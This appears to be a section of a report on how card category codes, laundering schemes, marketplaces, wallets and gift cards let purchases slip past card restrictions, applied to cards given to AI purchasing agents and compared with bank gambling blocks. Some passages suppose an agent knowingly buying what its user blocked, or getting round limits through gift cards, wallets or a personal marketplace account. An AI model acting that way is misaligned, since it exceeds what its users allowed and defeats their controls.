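A merchant can also have the wrong code because it lied about its business. The simplest way is to declare a false category when opening an account with an acquirer, so that an online casino appears as a toy shop. The other way is transaction laundering, in which a business passes its charges through an account that an acquirer approved for someone else. The *Visa Ecosystem Risk Programs Guide* (Visa, 2024) describes this as an unknown business using an approved merchant's payment credentials to sell undisclosed goods or services. American regulators call it credit card laundering.

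An acquirer that discovers a false declaration can correct the code. Transaction laundering is harder to fix because the code may be right for the business that holds the account. The charge shows that business's name, category and country, and nothing in the authorization request points to the real seller. Visa's risk guide for payment facilitators and marketplaces lists miscoded gambling and transaction laundering as separate problems, although one scheme can involve both.

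Billing under another company's name can also be lawful. Some software makers sell through a merchant of record, a company that takes the customer's payment in its own name and handles the sale. According to LexBlog, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused one such company, Paddle, of charging tech-support customers through its own account without registering as a payment facilitator or vetting the sellers as the card networks require. A customer who saw only Paddle's name on a statement could not have told whether the arrangement was proper.

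### What merchants gain

Some businesses disguise themselves because they could not otherwise take cards. In a complaint quoted by Payments Dive, the FTC says that laundering lets merchants avoid checks they might fail under their real identity, for example because of earlier fraud or too many disputed charges.

Cost is another reason merchants disguise what they sell. The Green Sheet, a trade publication for payment companies, reported in August 2023 that Visa charged $950 to register a merchant in certain high-risk trades and $950 each year after that. The acquirer paid up to $100,000 a year for the right to serve such merchants. A small acquirer with four of them would pay up to $25,000 for each, so it has little reason to accept them openly. The Green Sheet also reported that Visa was adding a fee of 10 cents plus 0.1 percent to online gambling, dating and some direct-marketing transactions.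 Avoiding that fee saves 15 cents on a $50 sale, which seems too little to justify the risk of fraud charges.

Issuers may also approve more charges from a merchant that looks safer. The FTC alleges that Humboldt Merchant Services, a payment processor, moved high-risk accounts to an affiliate's identification number, which issuers associated with safer merchants. An internal analysis put the approval rate at 82 percent under the affiliate's number and 47 percent under Humboldt's own. If the two groups of charges were otherwise similar, the move gained 35 approvals per 100 attempts, or $1,750 in sales at $50 each. The groups may well have differed, but even a fraction of that gain would exceed the saving on Visa's extra fee.

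### Cases from courts and regulators

The best-documented case involves cannabis, which some American states allow but federal law prohibits. Ruben Weigand and Hamid Akhavan helped the delivery company Eaze take card payments that banks' policies forbade. *Two Architects Of Fraudulent Scheme Sentenced For Processing Over $150 Million*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, summarizes the trial evidence. The charges went through more than a dozen fake online shops that claimed to sell goods such as dog products, diving gear and face cream. The conspirators also had the charges labeled with false category codes, including those for freight, jewelry, stenographic services, department stores, music shops and cosmetics.

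A jury convicted both men in March 2021. The judge sentenced Akhavan to 30 months in prison, fined him $100,000 and ordered him to forfeit about $17.2 million. Weigand received 15 months, a $50,000 fine and a forfeiture order for $384,000. Law360's *SDNY Jury Convicts 2 Of Tricking Banks On Pot Transactions* reports that their lawyers had argued the men never intended to fool the banks and card companies, which made money from the sales. The jury rejected that defense, but the fees are relevant to enforcement because companies that earn them lose income when they stop disguised charges.

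In September 2026 the FTC sued the payment processor Humboldt and announced a settlement the same day. National Law Review's *FTC Targets Payment Processor in Proposed $12 Million Sham-Merchant Settlement* describes the case. The FTC alleges that Humboldt opened more than 1,000 accounts connected to a laundering network and processed at least $139 million through shell companies between January 2021 and January 2024. The businesses behind them allegedly billed people without permission. According to the FTC, some applications described one-time sales of small travel-size products when the merchants were selling trials that led to further charges, and Humboldt gave these merchants lower-risk codes.

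Humboldt agreed to pay $12 million but admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement needs the court's approval. The company says the events took place under former leaders. The claims against it are allegations, unlike the facts prosecutors proved in the cannabis case, but they are detailed and rely heavily on Humboldt's own records. In one of those records, a senior underwriter told management in 2019 that staff had noticed sham applications for years and had been told to ignore them.

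About a week earlier, the FTC had settled with Nuvei, a Canadian payment company. The FTC alleged that Nuvei processed more than $30 million for Reimage, an offshore tech-support scam, between 2017 and 2023. Nuvei agreed to pay $4.85 million, according to National Law Review's *Calling Payment Processors ‘Crucial Intermediaries Between Businesses and Consumers,’ FTC Cracks Down*. In its complaint, the FTC accused Nuvei of submitting misleading descriptions of Reimage's business and running charges through companies that did not sell Reimage's products. The FTC also alleged that Nuvei kept processing payments after a card network warned and fined it in 2020, according to National Law Review's *FTC Announces Settlement and Articulates Knowledge Standard for Payment-Processor Liability*.

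A court found that another processor had breached a 2015 order by helping merchants shift charges among accounts to avoid fraud monitoring. The court imposed $6.5 million in sanctions but refused to ban the executives from the industry, according to Mondaq.

These sums cover only the schemes that investigators found. There appears to be no reliable estimate of the total, and the companies best placed to make one have a stake in the result, since monitoring firms benefit if the problem looks large and networks and processors benefit if it looks small. G2, the monitoring company quoted earlier on miscoding, says in Digital Transactions that gadget sites are common fronts for laundering, but it gives no count. If G2 is right, a card restricted to computer and electronics shops, like the one for the keyboard, may be more exposed than most to disguised merchants.

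### How acquirers and networks look for disguised merchants

Visa holds acquirers responsible for what their merchants do, so they do most of the checking. Visa's 2024 guide requires controls against hidden illegal sales but only recommends particular methods.

In a website review, the acquirer checks that the site sells only what the merchant declared and that its checkout works. The guide's warning signs include a recently registered web address, copied photos, and vague pages about the company or its shipping. The review catches careless fakes, but the cannabis scheme's fake shops had their own websites, and a front that also sells real goods would be even harder to spot.

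A test purchase from the front business shows only that the front works. To expose laundering, an investigator has to buy from the hidden business and see whose name appears on the charge, which requires already suspecting that business.

Visa suggests looking for unusually many charges, repeated similar amounts, and sales that don't suit the declared business. For example, restaurant sales normally peak at lunch and dinner, so a business declared as a restaurant would deserve a closer look if it had steady sales all night. Yeh and colleagues tried to automate such comparisons in 2020, but their study doesn't show how many disguised merchants Visa catches today.

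A high rate of disputed charges is often the clearest sign of fraud. According to the complaint against Humboldt, the accounts it moved had a dispute rate above 7 percent, compared with 0.08 percent for the affiliate's number as a whole. The proposed settlement would require Humboldt to immediately investigate certain merchants if they had more than 50 disputes and a dispute rate above 1 percent in two of the previous six months. Humboldt would have to close the merchant's accounts within 60 days unless a written report cleared the merchant.

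Disputes are much less useful when the buyer is satisfied. Eaze's customers wanted cannabis and presumably received it, so they had little reason to complain to their banks. An agent that knowingly buys something its user tried to block also has little reason to complain, so nobody disputes the charge unless the user notices it.

More recent evidence comes mainly from enforcement cases, and it suggests that detection was only part of the problem. Mastercard's reviews had identified suspicious patterns across thousands of Humboldt accounts by 2019, according to the FTC, yet the alleged shell accounts were still operating in 2024. There appears to be no public test of how well current detection software works. Mastercard has nonetheless reduced penalties for acquirers that use monitoring, according to *Visa Integrity Risk Program*, a guide from Nuvei, which settled with the FTC. This gives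 acquirers a reason to buy monitoring even if they don't know how well it works.

### Visa's Integrity Risk Program

Visa introduced its Integrity Risk Program in 2023 to keep illegal sales off its network. The program covers legal trades that attract illegal sellers and sorts those trades into three tiers. Acquirers must register before serving merchants in them. The Green Sheet reported the fees below in 2023, and they may have changed.

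| Tier | Main concern | Examples | Acquirer's annual fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious harm to health, safety or well-being | Online gambling, pharmacies, dating and adult content | $100,000 |
| 2 | Financial harm to individuals | Online cryptocurrency services, file sharing and games of skill | $100,000 |
| 3 | Breaches of regulations or deceptive marketing | Outbound telemarketing, some trading platforms, and subscriptions that renew unless the customer cancels | $25,000 |

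The Green Sheet put the maximum charge for breaking the program's rules at $400,000, well below the seven-figure penalties that G2 reports. Visa can also suspend an acquirer from the program, according to Visa's *Combatting illegal activity*.

Penalties of this size give acquirers a strong reason to look for disguised casinos and pharmacies. But the registration fees also give some merchants a reason to hide, and outsiders can't easily separate the two effects. The program also does little for a user who only wants to stop an agent from buying ordinary goods such as games consoles.

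### What this does to a card's limits

Suppose a company blocks gambling on an agent's card, and the agent pays $80 to a casino that bills as a toy shop. The toy-shop code isn't on the block list, so the issuer approves the charge. The company gets no decline notice, and the transaction record shows an $80 purchase of toys, so the block appears to be working.

A card that blocked only pharmacies and tobacco shops would have allowed all six false codes listed in the cannabis case. The broad toner list from the previous section would have allowed one, because it includes department stores. The narrow list, with its two office-supply codes, would have allowed none, but this is partly luck, since another scheme could use an office-supply code.

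An allow list of known merchants is stronger, because a disguised seller would need to use the account of a merchant on the list. A person should choose the merchants, preferably from past orders that arrived as expected, because an agent may pick a fake shop and get a card that works only there.

Caps still apply whatever the merchant claims to sell. A single-use card should also stop the later charges when a supposed one-time purchase turns out to be a trial subscription. Neither control prevents the first bad purchase, so someone still needs to read the statements. These signs deserve a closer look:

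- The merchant's name doesn't match the shop in the agent's order record. Some of Eaze's customers did not recognize the charges on their statements for this reason.
- The name and category don't fit each other, such as a pet shop with a freight code.
- The merchant's country differs from the one the shop gave.
- Orders from one shop appear under several merchant names.
- A charge has no matching order, receipt or delivery.
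- A small one-time purchase leads to further charges.

Most of these mismatches have innocent explanations. A shop's legal name may differ from its trading name, or it may use another company to take payments. The agent's order record is usually enough to check the charge if it includes the shop's web address, the items and the total. If the record doesn't explain the charge, the user should freeze the card and ask the issuer about the charge. Reporting it can also help other customers, because Visa requires an acquirer to review a merchant when documents from an issuer suggest that the merchant's business doesn't match its merchant category code.

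## Sellers hidden behind marketplaces, payment facilitators and wallets

Honest sellers can also be hard to identify from a card charge, because many let another company take the payment. The same shop could sell the office its toner through its own website, a marketplace or a wallet, and the issuer might receive a different name and category code each time. The issuer would then approve some of these charges and decline others, because the toner card allows only two office-supply codes.

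### Who counts as the seller

Visa defines a merchant as an entity that represents itself to the buyer as selling goods or services. When it is unclear who the merchant is, Visa considers whose brand the customer sees, who owns or holds the goods, who books the sale, not just a commission, as revenue, and who handles service and returns (*Beyond the Acquirer*, 2024).

A reseller passes these tests even if another company supplied the goods. Visa's example is a department store that leases floor space to perfume companies. The perfume companies own the perfume, but the store is the merchant because customers can pay at any till and the store resolves disputes. The issuer receives the store's name and code, but no information about the perfume company.

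A payment facilitator takes card payments for many smaller merchants under its own arrangement with an acquirer. It signs up merchants on the acquirer's behalf, receives their money from the acquirer, or does both. Each smaller business is still the merchant. Once a merchant's Visa sales pass $1 million a year, the acquirer must become a party to that merchant's contract with the facilitator.

A marketplace is a platform that brings together many sellers and buyers and handles payment itself. Only the marketplace has a contract with the acquirer. According to Peach Payments, a payment processor, Visa also requires the marketplace to display its brand more prominently than the sellers' names, accept financial liability for disputes, and resolve them with a binding decision or a money-back guarantee. Buyers can see which seller they are buying from, but the receipt is in the marketplace's name,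 even when one payment covers several sellers.

Some sites that look like marketplaces don't meet this definition. Visa gives the example of a site for vintage car parts where each seller arranges its own payments. On such a site, the issuer should receive the individual seller's details.

A staged digital wallet gives the user an account that can hold money. According to Visa's guide to digital wallets (2024), the user can load this account from a card in advance. If the balance is too low for a purchase, the wallet can charge the card at that moment, which Visa calls back-to-back funding. The wallets on most phones instead pass the card details to the shop, which charges the card as usual, so the issuer receives the shop's own name and code.

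Visa classifies each transaction separately, because some companies are the merchant for certain sales and an intermediary for others. Visa could therefore classify an agent's two purchases from the same website differently.

### The name on the charge

Visa's merchant name field holds 25 characters, including spaces and symbols. A longer name needs an abbreviation that leaves its distinctive part intact, so cutting it off after the 25th character is not enough. The rules for what goes in the field depend on the arrangement:

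- A reseller uses its own name, like any other merchant.
- A facilitator may show the sponsored merchant's name alone, or its own name (or an abbreviation), an asterisk and the merchant's name. It should choose the version the cardholder is more likely to recognize. Both names are compulsory when a customer goes from certain high-risk merchants' sites to a high-risk facilitator to pay.
- A marketplace may show only its own name. It can choose to add an asterisk and the retailer's name.
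- A staged wallet shows the wallet operator's name when the user loads money. For a back-to-back charge, it must add an asterisk and the retailer's name.

The October 2025 edition of Visa's manual keeps these rules.

Merchants may put an order or reference number after the asterisk on a card statement instead of a seller's name. *Amazon Marketplace charges*, a guide from the corporate-card company Brex, lists 12 statement examples. Each consists of `AMAZON MARK*` followed by a nine-character code, such as `172NQ1AK3`, and none names the seller.

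The cardholder's statement won't identify the retailer behind a marketplace either. Visa tells issuers to pass on the name field unaltered. Its rules require the statement to identify the merchant, the sponsored merchant and its facilitator, or the wallet operator and retailer, but they don't mention a marketplace's retailers. American Express' *Visa Marketplace Mandate*, instructions for a payment gateway that also handles Visa cards, tells registered marketplaces not to send details of individual retailers. Marketplaces instead report whether the retailers in an order are domestic, foreign or both. If the payment goes through the acquirer Worldpay, they must also give a foreign retailer's country.

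A country limit on the card doesn't help either. Visa requires marketplace charges to show the marketplace's location, even if the retailer is in another country. A card restricted to American merchants would therefore allow a payment to a foreign seller through an American marketplace.

### The toner order by each route

Suppose a shop called Harbor Office Supplies sells the two cartridges for $138 including shipping. It takes cards on its own website, either directly or through a facilitator called Tillway. It also sells on a general marketplace called Markethall and accepts a staged wallet called Pouch. A department store buys the same cartridges from Harbor and resells them. (All these names are invented.)

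The table compares these routes under the two allow lists from the section on choosing categories. The narrow list has only the two office-supply codes, and the broad list adds department stores and marketplaces.

| Route | Name the issuer receives | Code | Narrow list | Broad list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor's site, through its own acquirer | `HARBOR OFFICE SUPPLIES` | 5943, office supplies | Approved | Approved |
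| Harbor's site, through Tillway | The same, or `TW*HARBOR OFFICE SUPPLIES` | 5943 | Approved | Approved |
| Department store | The store's name | 5311, department stores | Declined | Approved |
| Markethall | `MARKETHALL`, perhaps with Harbor's name | 5262, marketplaces | Declined | Approved |
| Pouch, loaded beforehand | `POUCH` | 6051, which includes account funding | Declined | Declined |
| Pouch, charging the card for this order | `POUCH*HARBOR OFFICE SUPP.` | 5943 | Approved | Approved |

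The facilitator causes the least trouble for a category limit. Visa requires it to evaluate every sponsored merchant and assign the code that best fits that merchant's business. If Tillway does this properly, its charge has the same code as a charge made directly by the merchant.

If the agent loads $138 into the Pouch wallet before buying the toner, the load is declined, but if Pouch charges the card during the purchase, the charge is approved. Adding code 6051 to the list would allow the load, but it would also allow purchases of foreign currency, cryptocurrency and money orders. It's safer to have the agent enter the card directly at the shop.

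A wallet may also charge the card a different amount from the purchase price. In Visa's example, a customer with $25 in a wallet makes a $100 purchase, and the wallet may charge the card $100, $75 to cover the difference, or $25 three times. If Pouch already held $40, the agent could place a $180 toner order that charged the card $140, which is within its $149.99 cap. A $50 per-charge cap would not stop a $100 purchase funded in $25 loads. A single-use card would accept the first load and decline the next, so the money would stay in the wallet and the agent could not buy the toner.

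### Whether to allow marketplace code 5262

Visa reserves code 5262 for registered online marketplaces selling a range of goods or services that might otherwise have different codes. A marketplace with only one line of business must use the code for that line. Allowing 5262 therefore lets the card be used for nearly any ordinary product. Harbor's toner and another seller's games console would both appear as `MARKETHALL` with the same code.

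Visa doesn't allow travel agents or sellers in certain high-risk trades to sell through registered marketplaces, and franchisees need the brand owner's permission. If marketplaces follow these rules, adding category code 5262 to an allow list should not let the card pay online casinos.

Blocking the code also declines purchases the office wants. Suppose that 25 of its 100 wanted purchases and six of its 10 unwanted ones would go through general marketplaces. At the earlier costs of $5 for a false decline and $100 for an unwanted purchase, blocking 5262 costs $125 and allowing it costs $600. Blocking is cheaper unless a false decline costs more than $24, which is possible if some supplies are hard to find elsewhere.

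A block on 5262 also misses some marketplaces. Visa's manual says that a marketplace with several lines of goods "may" use 5262, but it also describes using the category code for whichever line has the most sales. American Express, by contrast, tells registered marketplaces to obtain 5262 before they use its gateway.

An issuer may also be able to recognize a marketplace by an identification number, which Peach Payments says every registered marketplace must include in its transactions. This could work even when the marketplace has a department-store code, but the number would not identify the retailer. None of the card settings compared earlier in the report uses this number.

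### Codes that large platforms have used

Shoppers provide the best dated evidence on actual platforms. OzBargain's *Merchant Category Codes of Retailers*, a page on an Australian bargain-hunting site, collects codes that users found on their own transactions.

| Platform | Reported code | Last checked |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Australia | 5399, miscellaneous general merchandise | August 2023 |
| eBay, purchase from Bing Lee's store | 5311, department stores | May 2023 |
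| Bing Lee's own website | 5732, electronics | October 2023 |
| DoorDash | 5812, restaurants | May 2023 |
| Menulog | 5814, fast food, with some reports of 5812 | May 2023 |
| Hungry Panda | 7299, miscellaneous services | September 2023 |
| Booking.com and Expedia | 4722, travel agencies | February 2024 |
| Apple's online store | 5732, electronics | December 2023 |
| Qantas Marketplace | 3012, Qantas | January 2025 |

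These are volunteers' reports from one country, most don't name the card network, and the newest is from January 2025, so they aren't reliable enough to copy into an allow list. They do show that a seller's category code can change depending on where the buyer makes the purchase. Bing Lee, an electronics retailer, had an electronics code on its own site and a department-store code through eBay. A card restricted to electronics shops would have approved a purchase on Bing Lee's site but declined one made through eBay.

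Neither Amazon nor eBay had code 5262 in these reports, so blocking that code would not have stopped purchases from either. They may have changed codes since. The broad toner list would have allowed the eBay purchase, but the narrow one would not.

DoorDash and Menulog fit Visa's rule that a marketplace with one line of business uses that line's code. If such a service also delivers groceries or alcohol under its restaurant code, a category list cannot separate those orders from meals. A card that allowed only restaurants would have wrongly declined a Hungry Panda order because Hungry Panda had a miscellaneous code.

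Travel platforms have a similar problem. A card that allowed airlines and hotels but not travel agencies would have declined a payment to Booking.com or Expedia. The same card could have paid for goods on Qantas Marketplace, the airline's shopping site, because the site had the airline's merchant category code.

There appears to be no dated public report of which category code app stores use. OzBargain doesn't establish whether purchases from Apple's App Store have the same code as hardware from Apple's online store. Visa's codes for digital goods include 5816 for games and 5818 for sellers of several kinds of digital goods. Blocking only 5816 would not stop purchases from an app store that used 5818. A small test purchase would show which code applies.

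Some of OzBargain's reports also suggest that wallets change codes more than Visa's rules imply. A card purchase from Chemist Warehouse in September 2023 had the pharmacy code, but a PayPal purchase there in April 2024 had a miscellaneous retail code. Under Visa's guide, a back-to-back charge should have the seller's code. The reports don't show which network or kind of PayPal payment the shopper used, so they don't prove that anyone broke the rule. Even so, a card that blocked the pharmacy code would have allowed the PayPal purchase.

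### Gift cards and stored value

A gift card lets an agent make later purchases that the payment card's issuer cannot see. If the agent uses the toner card to buy a $140 gift card from an office-supply shop, the issuer approves the charge and the toner card closes because it allows only one payment. The agent can still spend the gift card balance next month, in several orders, on anything the shop sells.

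Category codes don't reliably identify gift cards. OzBargain users reported that gift cards at the supermarkets ALDI and Coles had the same code as groceries. The OzBargain page lists gift cards under 12 codes, including the codes for petrol stations, restaurants, liquor shops and ticket agencies. Prezzee, a specialist gift card seller, had a general-merchandise code when shoppers paid directly or with Apple Pay, but a digital-goods code when they paid through PayPal.

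An agent could buy a gift card without trying to get around its limits. If someone asks it to find the lowest price for toner, it may notice that paying with a discounted gift card is cheaper. The instruction "buy toner from this shop" doesn't clearly rule that out, so a user who doesn't want the agent to buy gift cards should say so explicitly.

Stored-value wallets work much the same way, except that the user must load money before spending it. Visa assigns them code 6540 if most payments go to sellers connected to the wallet, 4829 if most are transfers between people, or 6012 if the operator qualifies as a financial institution. Some of these wallets come with a prepaid card that works wherever its network is accepted. Once the agent has loaded such a wallet, the issuer of the original card no longer controls where the agent spends the money.

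Leaving these three codes and 6051 off an allow list blocks many wallet loads, but not all. When a company runs a wallet for its own single brand and category, Visa treats a load as an ordinary purchase with the company's usual code. Topping up a balance at an office-supply shop can therefore look the same as buying toner there.

Visa has a stricter rule for wallets that serve gambling sites and some other high-risk sellers. The operator must either keep a separate balance for those sellers or use those sellers' category code for every load. A gambling block on the card can then stop loads meant for a casino. But if the operator uses the gambling code for every load, the block also stops loads meant for ordinary purchases.

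### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to buy only from direct sellers. The manager leaves 5262 and the wallet codes off the list and tells the agent to pay each shop by card on its own site. The office then loses access to sellers that sell only on marketplaces, may pay more for shipping, and gives its card number to more shops. This is probably still the best choice for toner, because many ordinary shops sell it.

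If the office needs a marketplace, the platform's own business-account controls may be more precise than the card's. The platform has the seller and product details before it charges the card, so it can offer an approved-seller list, product limits or a person's approval of each order. The manager has to check which of these each platform provides and set them up separately on each one. The controls also apply only to the business account, so an agent that has the card number could open a personal account on the same marketplace and pay without them. It's better for a person to save the card in the business account and keep the number from the agent.

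A separate card with low spending caps limits the loss without needing to identify the seller. For example, a $30 cap per charge and a $100 cap per month would suit pens and cables. The agent could still waste $100 each month, and the card would decline a $138 toner order.

The office can find the information missing from the card charge by checking receipts afterwards. A person should open the order on the marketplace's site and compare the seller, items and total with the request. The agent's summary is weaker evidence because it may repeat any misunderstanding that led to a wrong purchase.

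In the earlier example, allowing 5262 led to 31 marketplace orders, six of them unwanted. Suppose checking each order costs $1 in staff time and the office gets a full refund on four of the unwanted orders. The checks cost $31 and the other two unwanted orders lose $200, so the total is $231 instead of $600. Blocking the code is still cheaper, at $125, if each false decline costs $5, but allowing it with checks is cheaper if a false decline costs more than $9.24. Refunds are less likely for gift cards, since the agent may have spent the balance before anyone reads the receipt.

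## Testing a category block: what bank gambling blocks stop and miss

A gambling block is a bank setting that declines card payments to betting and casino merchants. Starling and Monzo introduced it in Britain in 2018, a year after the charity Money and Mental Health recommended it. *Three ways firms can improve the Bank Gambling Block* (Bond, 2025) reports that 81 percent of firms had one by 2024. Customers choose the block for themselves, which makes it a large real-world test of the kind of category restriction a company might put on an agent's card.

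### How the block works

The customer usually switches the block on in the bank's app. The issuer then declines any charge with a gambling code. Hörnle, Jones and colleagues interviewed British banks for *A Unique Position and a Difficult Challenge* (2024) and found that the banks rely on code 7995, which covers betting, lottery tickets, casino chips and racetrack wagers. Visa has three more codes for the United States: 7800 for government lotteries, 7801 for licensed online casinos and 7802 for licensed horse and dog racing. An American block that listed only 7995 would not stop a payment to a casino with code 7801.

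Switching the block off takes longer because banks impose a delay, called a cooling-off period, between the customer's request and the first gambling payment they will approve. The delay lasted 48 to 72 hours at the banks that Hörnle and colleagues interviewed, and three banks had chosen 72 hours to cover a long weekend. Monzo lets customers choose a delay of between 24 hours and 364 days, according to Bond. None of the banks interviewed thought a permanent block was feasible. They said customers were entitled to spend their own money as they liked and would move to another bank.

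The block applies to a card rather than the whole account, so a customer with two cards has to block both. Many banks kept the block when they replaced a lost or stolen card, but most dropped it when they replaced an expired one. Many also left out business accounts unless someone asked, so a company's card for its agent may not have a block even if the owner's personal card does.

### Why gambling suits a category block

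Visa normally requires a merchant's category code to match its main business, but a website that takes bets must use 7995 for all its transactions, whatever else it sells. Suppose a football club's website sells £900,000 of shirts a year and takes £100,000 in bets through the same checkout. Every charge should have code 7995, so a block on that code stops the bets but also declines the shirt purchases. Visa's rule reduces leakage but causes false declines like these.

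For in-person sales, a merchant uses code 7995 only for the gambling itself, so a racecourse café can have a restaurant code. Visa's rule for the three American codes is harder to follow, because it requires them for all of a merchant's transactions but also tells merchants that sell other things to use the appropriate code for those sales.

Visa also requires services that convert card payments into cryptocurrency to use code 7995, instead of their usual 6051, when the payment loads a gambling wallet. A gambling block can then stop the payment.

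The instruction "no gambling" also fits the codes unusually well because it describes a kind of business, unlike "buy toner", which describes a product that shops sell under at least 11 codes. Acquirers also risk large penalties over disguised casinos. If category codes can express any restriction well, they should express this one. But gambling is a harder test than toner in one respect, because some customers badly want to get around the block and some operators profit from helping them, while toner dealers have little reason to disguise their business.

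Even here, the category doesn't cover everything a customer might call gambling. Visa allows daily fantasy sports to use 5816, the code for digital games. Two banks told Hörnle and colleagues about complaints over online games coded as arcades (7994), where players bought a cheap ticket for a chance to win a valuable prize, such as a car. Three banks had complaints about video games, including purchases of loot boxes, which contain random prizes.

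The banks didn't block cryptocurrency or high-risk trading either, saying that neither had its own code. That reason is weaker now for cryptocurrency, because Visa's April 2025 manual requires a separate indicator in the authorization request for cryptocurrency purchases. An issuer could in principle decline those purchases without blocking everything else under code 6051.

### What happened when people used the block

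The University of Bristol produced the first broad review of bank gambling blocks in 2020, summarized in *Report reveals the technology behind bank card gambling blockers works*. The researchers estimated that 28 million personal current accounts in Britain had no option to block gambling. They concluded that blocks could be effective, particularly alongside other self-exclusion tools, and recommended a delay of at least 48 hours on every block.

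The best transaction data come from Monzo. *Gambling bank transaction analysis, Part 1* (2021), by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organization, examined the records of 9,410 Monzo customers between May 2018 and November 2019, including, by design, many who used the block. For 353 gamblers in the sample, the records covered both the week before and the week after they first switched it on.

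| 353 gamblers | Week before | Week after | All days on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number who gambled | 160 | 14 | Not given |
| Average gambling deposits per day | £22.90 | £1.00 | £6.90 |
| Average cash withdrawals per day | £4.20 | £5.00 | £4.10 |

The number who gambled fell by 91 percent. Some of the 14 who still gambled may have switched the block off first, because 11 of the 353 who turned it on turned it off again within the week.

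The fall in deposits probably overstates the block's effect, because the study had no comparison group and people tended to switch the block on after an unusually heavy week. If their deposits would have returned to £6.90 a day anyway, the block accounts for £5.90 of the £21.90 fall, or about 27 percent. The share is probably higher, because the £6.90 average includes days when the block was on and these customers were hardly gambling. Even if the block accounts for only £5.90 a day, it removed most of their usual recorded gambling on this card.

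The records have a more serious weakness for measuring leakage. The researchers could count a payment as gambling only if Monzo had identified the merchant as a gambling operator, and the block depends on the same identification. A casino disguised as a toy shop would have got through the block and also been missing from the results. Eight of the 385 gamblers who used the block had gambling payments recorded on days after they activated it. Monzo may have added the merchants to its block list only later, the payments may have posted late, or the customers may have switched the block off and on again on the same day.

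Of those 385 gamblers, 138 (36 percent) lifted the block at least once, and 106 (28 percent) lifted it for more than 30 days. Among heavier gamblers, 43 percent lifted it, compared with 33 percent of lighter ones. Another bank told Hörnle and colleagues that over 90 percent of its customers left the block in place, but that figure includes non-gamblers, who made up 91 percent of block users at Monzo.

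Banks' own totals are harder to interpret. Bond reports that one firm blocked more than £9 million of gambling transactions in 2024. This shows heavy use of the block, but the total counts attempted payments. A customer who tries to deposit £100 five times may add £500 to the total and then deposit the £100 by bank transfer.

Newer research hasn't settled how much the block itself reduces gambling. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Financial institutions as harm reducers* (2026) tested two messages that promoted gambling tools in banking apps. Customers who saw them took up the tools slightly more often and deposited slightly less with gambling companies, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The trial tested the messages rather than the block, so a weak result doesn't mean the block is weak. No published trial appears to have given the block to some gamblers at random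 and withheld it from others.

People have confidence in bank gambling blocks. In *Voluntary Self-Exclusion and Contingency Management*, two British samples rated how strongly they would encourage someone with a gambling problem to use various tools, on a scale from one to seven. Bank blocks averaged 6.2 in one sample and 6.0 among students, higher than either a self-exclusion scheme for gambling sites or software that blocks those sites. These scores measure opinion, and most respondents had no way of knowing how much gambling the bank blocks miss.

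### Where gambling still gets through

According to the Behavioural Insights Team, Bristol's researchers found that between 15 and 35 percent of people who used a block had got around it, sometimes with cash. This is a share of people, so it doesn't show how much money they gambled despite the block. Someone who bought one lottery ticket with cash counts the same as someone who moved all their betting to another bank.

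| Route | Why the issuer doesn't stop it | What is known about its size |
|---|---|---|
| Cash or bank transfer | The block covers only card payments | Cash withdrawals at Monzo rose by £0.80 a day. No figure for transfers |
| Wallet | The issuer may see only the wallet operator | No measured share |
| Card or account elsewhere | Each block covers one card | Six in ten frequent online gamblers deposit from a single bank account |
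| Lottery ticket in an ordinary shop | The shop may charge for it under its usual code | No measured share |
| Unlicensed or dishonest operator | The operator sends a false code | Individual cases only |
| Gambling-like product | Its correct code isn't on the block list | Complaints at a few banks |

Cash looks like a minor way around the block in the Monzo data. Even if gamblers bet the whole increase in cash withdrawals, that cash would replace less than 4 percent of the fall in card deposits. But the data cover only one week after the block was turned on, and customers could also have withdrawn cash from another bank.

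Gamblers' other accounts may matter more. The Behavioural Insights Team surveyed 2,185 people for *Can spending limits in a banking app support safer gambling* (2023), the source of the figure in the table. Based on that figure, as many as four in ten frequent online gamblers may already have a second account or payment method to use when a bank declines a deposit.

Wallets hide gambling from researchers as well as from issuers. *Gambling among indebted individuals* examined about three million gambling transactions from customers of a debt-consolidation service. Records of payments made through an online payment service didn't necessarily name a gambling company, so the consolidation service filed them under "other online payments". Visa's special coding rule for wallets that serve gambling sites should let a block catch some card payments into those wallets, but the banks told Hörnle and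 colleagues that their blocks do not cover payments into outside wallets such as Skrill and PayPal.

Lottery tickets can get past a block without anyone trying to evade it. A shop should charge for a ticket separately under a gambling code, but a cashier may ring it up with other items, and the whole sale then has the shop's grocery code.

A British complaint shows how a dishonest operator can get around the block during a single purchase. A Halifax customer had blocked gambling on his card and then tried to pay an operator. Halifax declined the first requests because they had code 7995. The operator tried again with the code for financial investments and securities, and Halifax approved the charges. The customer had received a message for each payment saying it had been blocked.

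The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial companies, decided that Halifax wasn't responsible for the operator's false code. But it told Halifax to pay £500 for failing to notice the customer's binge, which included £35,000 sent to the operator in two days. In a separate case, the ombudsman said that a bank had no duty to stop a payment just because a casino was unlicensed.

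A decline notice therefore proves only that the issuer refused one request. The same merchant may have collected the money a few minutes later.

### Why an imperfect block can still help

A person who knows how to get around a gambling block may still benefit from it. Opening another account or finding a casino that miscodes its charges takes effort, and the urge to gamble may pass first. The cooling-off period also gives the urge time to pass. Nearly two-thirds of Monzo's gamblers never lifted the block during the period studied, although they could have done so at any time.

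The most useful design makes a restriction easy to tighten and slow to loosen. At one bank interviewed by Hörnle and colleagues, customers could lower their monthly gambling limit immediately but had to wait 72 hours to raise it. Other card controls, such as overall spending limits and blocks on foreign payments, had no delay, so customers could switch them off on impulse.

Some banks want people to phone before they lift a block, because staff can then offer help. The 2026 trial report suggests letting customers set and change blocks in the app, because having to contact staff puts people off. A bank can meet both aims by letting customers switch the block on in the app and requiring a call to switch it off.

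### Which lessons apply to a purchasing agent

Category codes have the same gaps when an AI agent places the order, because the issuer has no more information than when a person does. Replacement cards and business accounts need the same checks.

An agent may have fewer ways to pay than a gambler does. A gambler can withdraw cash or use another bank, but an agent whose only means of payment is one card can do neither. That advantage disappears if the agent can also use a wallet, make bank transfers or find a second card saved in the browser. A company should list every way the agent can pay and restrict each one.

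Most companies are also more like Monzo's non-gamblers than its gamblers. Many non-gamblers switch on the block to protect their account from fraud, and a company would mainly want it to stop mistakes and theft. A business that never buys from betting sites loses almost nothing to false declines. On a card that otherwise allows most categories, such a business should block 7995 and, for American merchants, 7800 to 7802. Adding 7994 and 5816 would cover some gambling-like games but also stop payments to ordinary arcades and game sellers.

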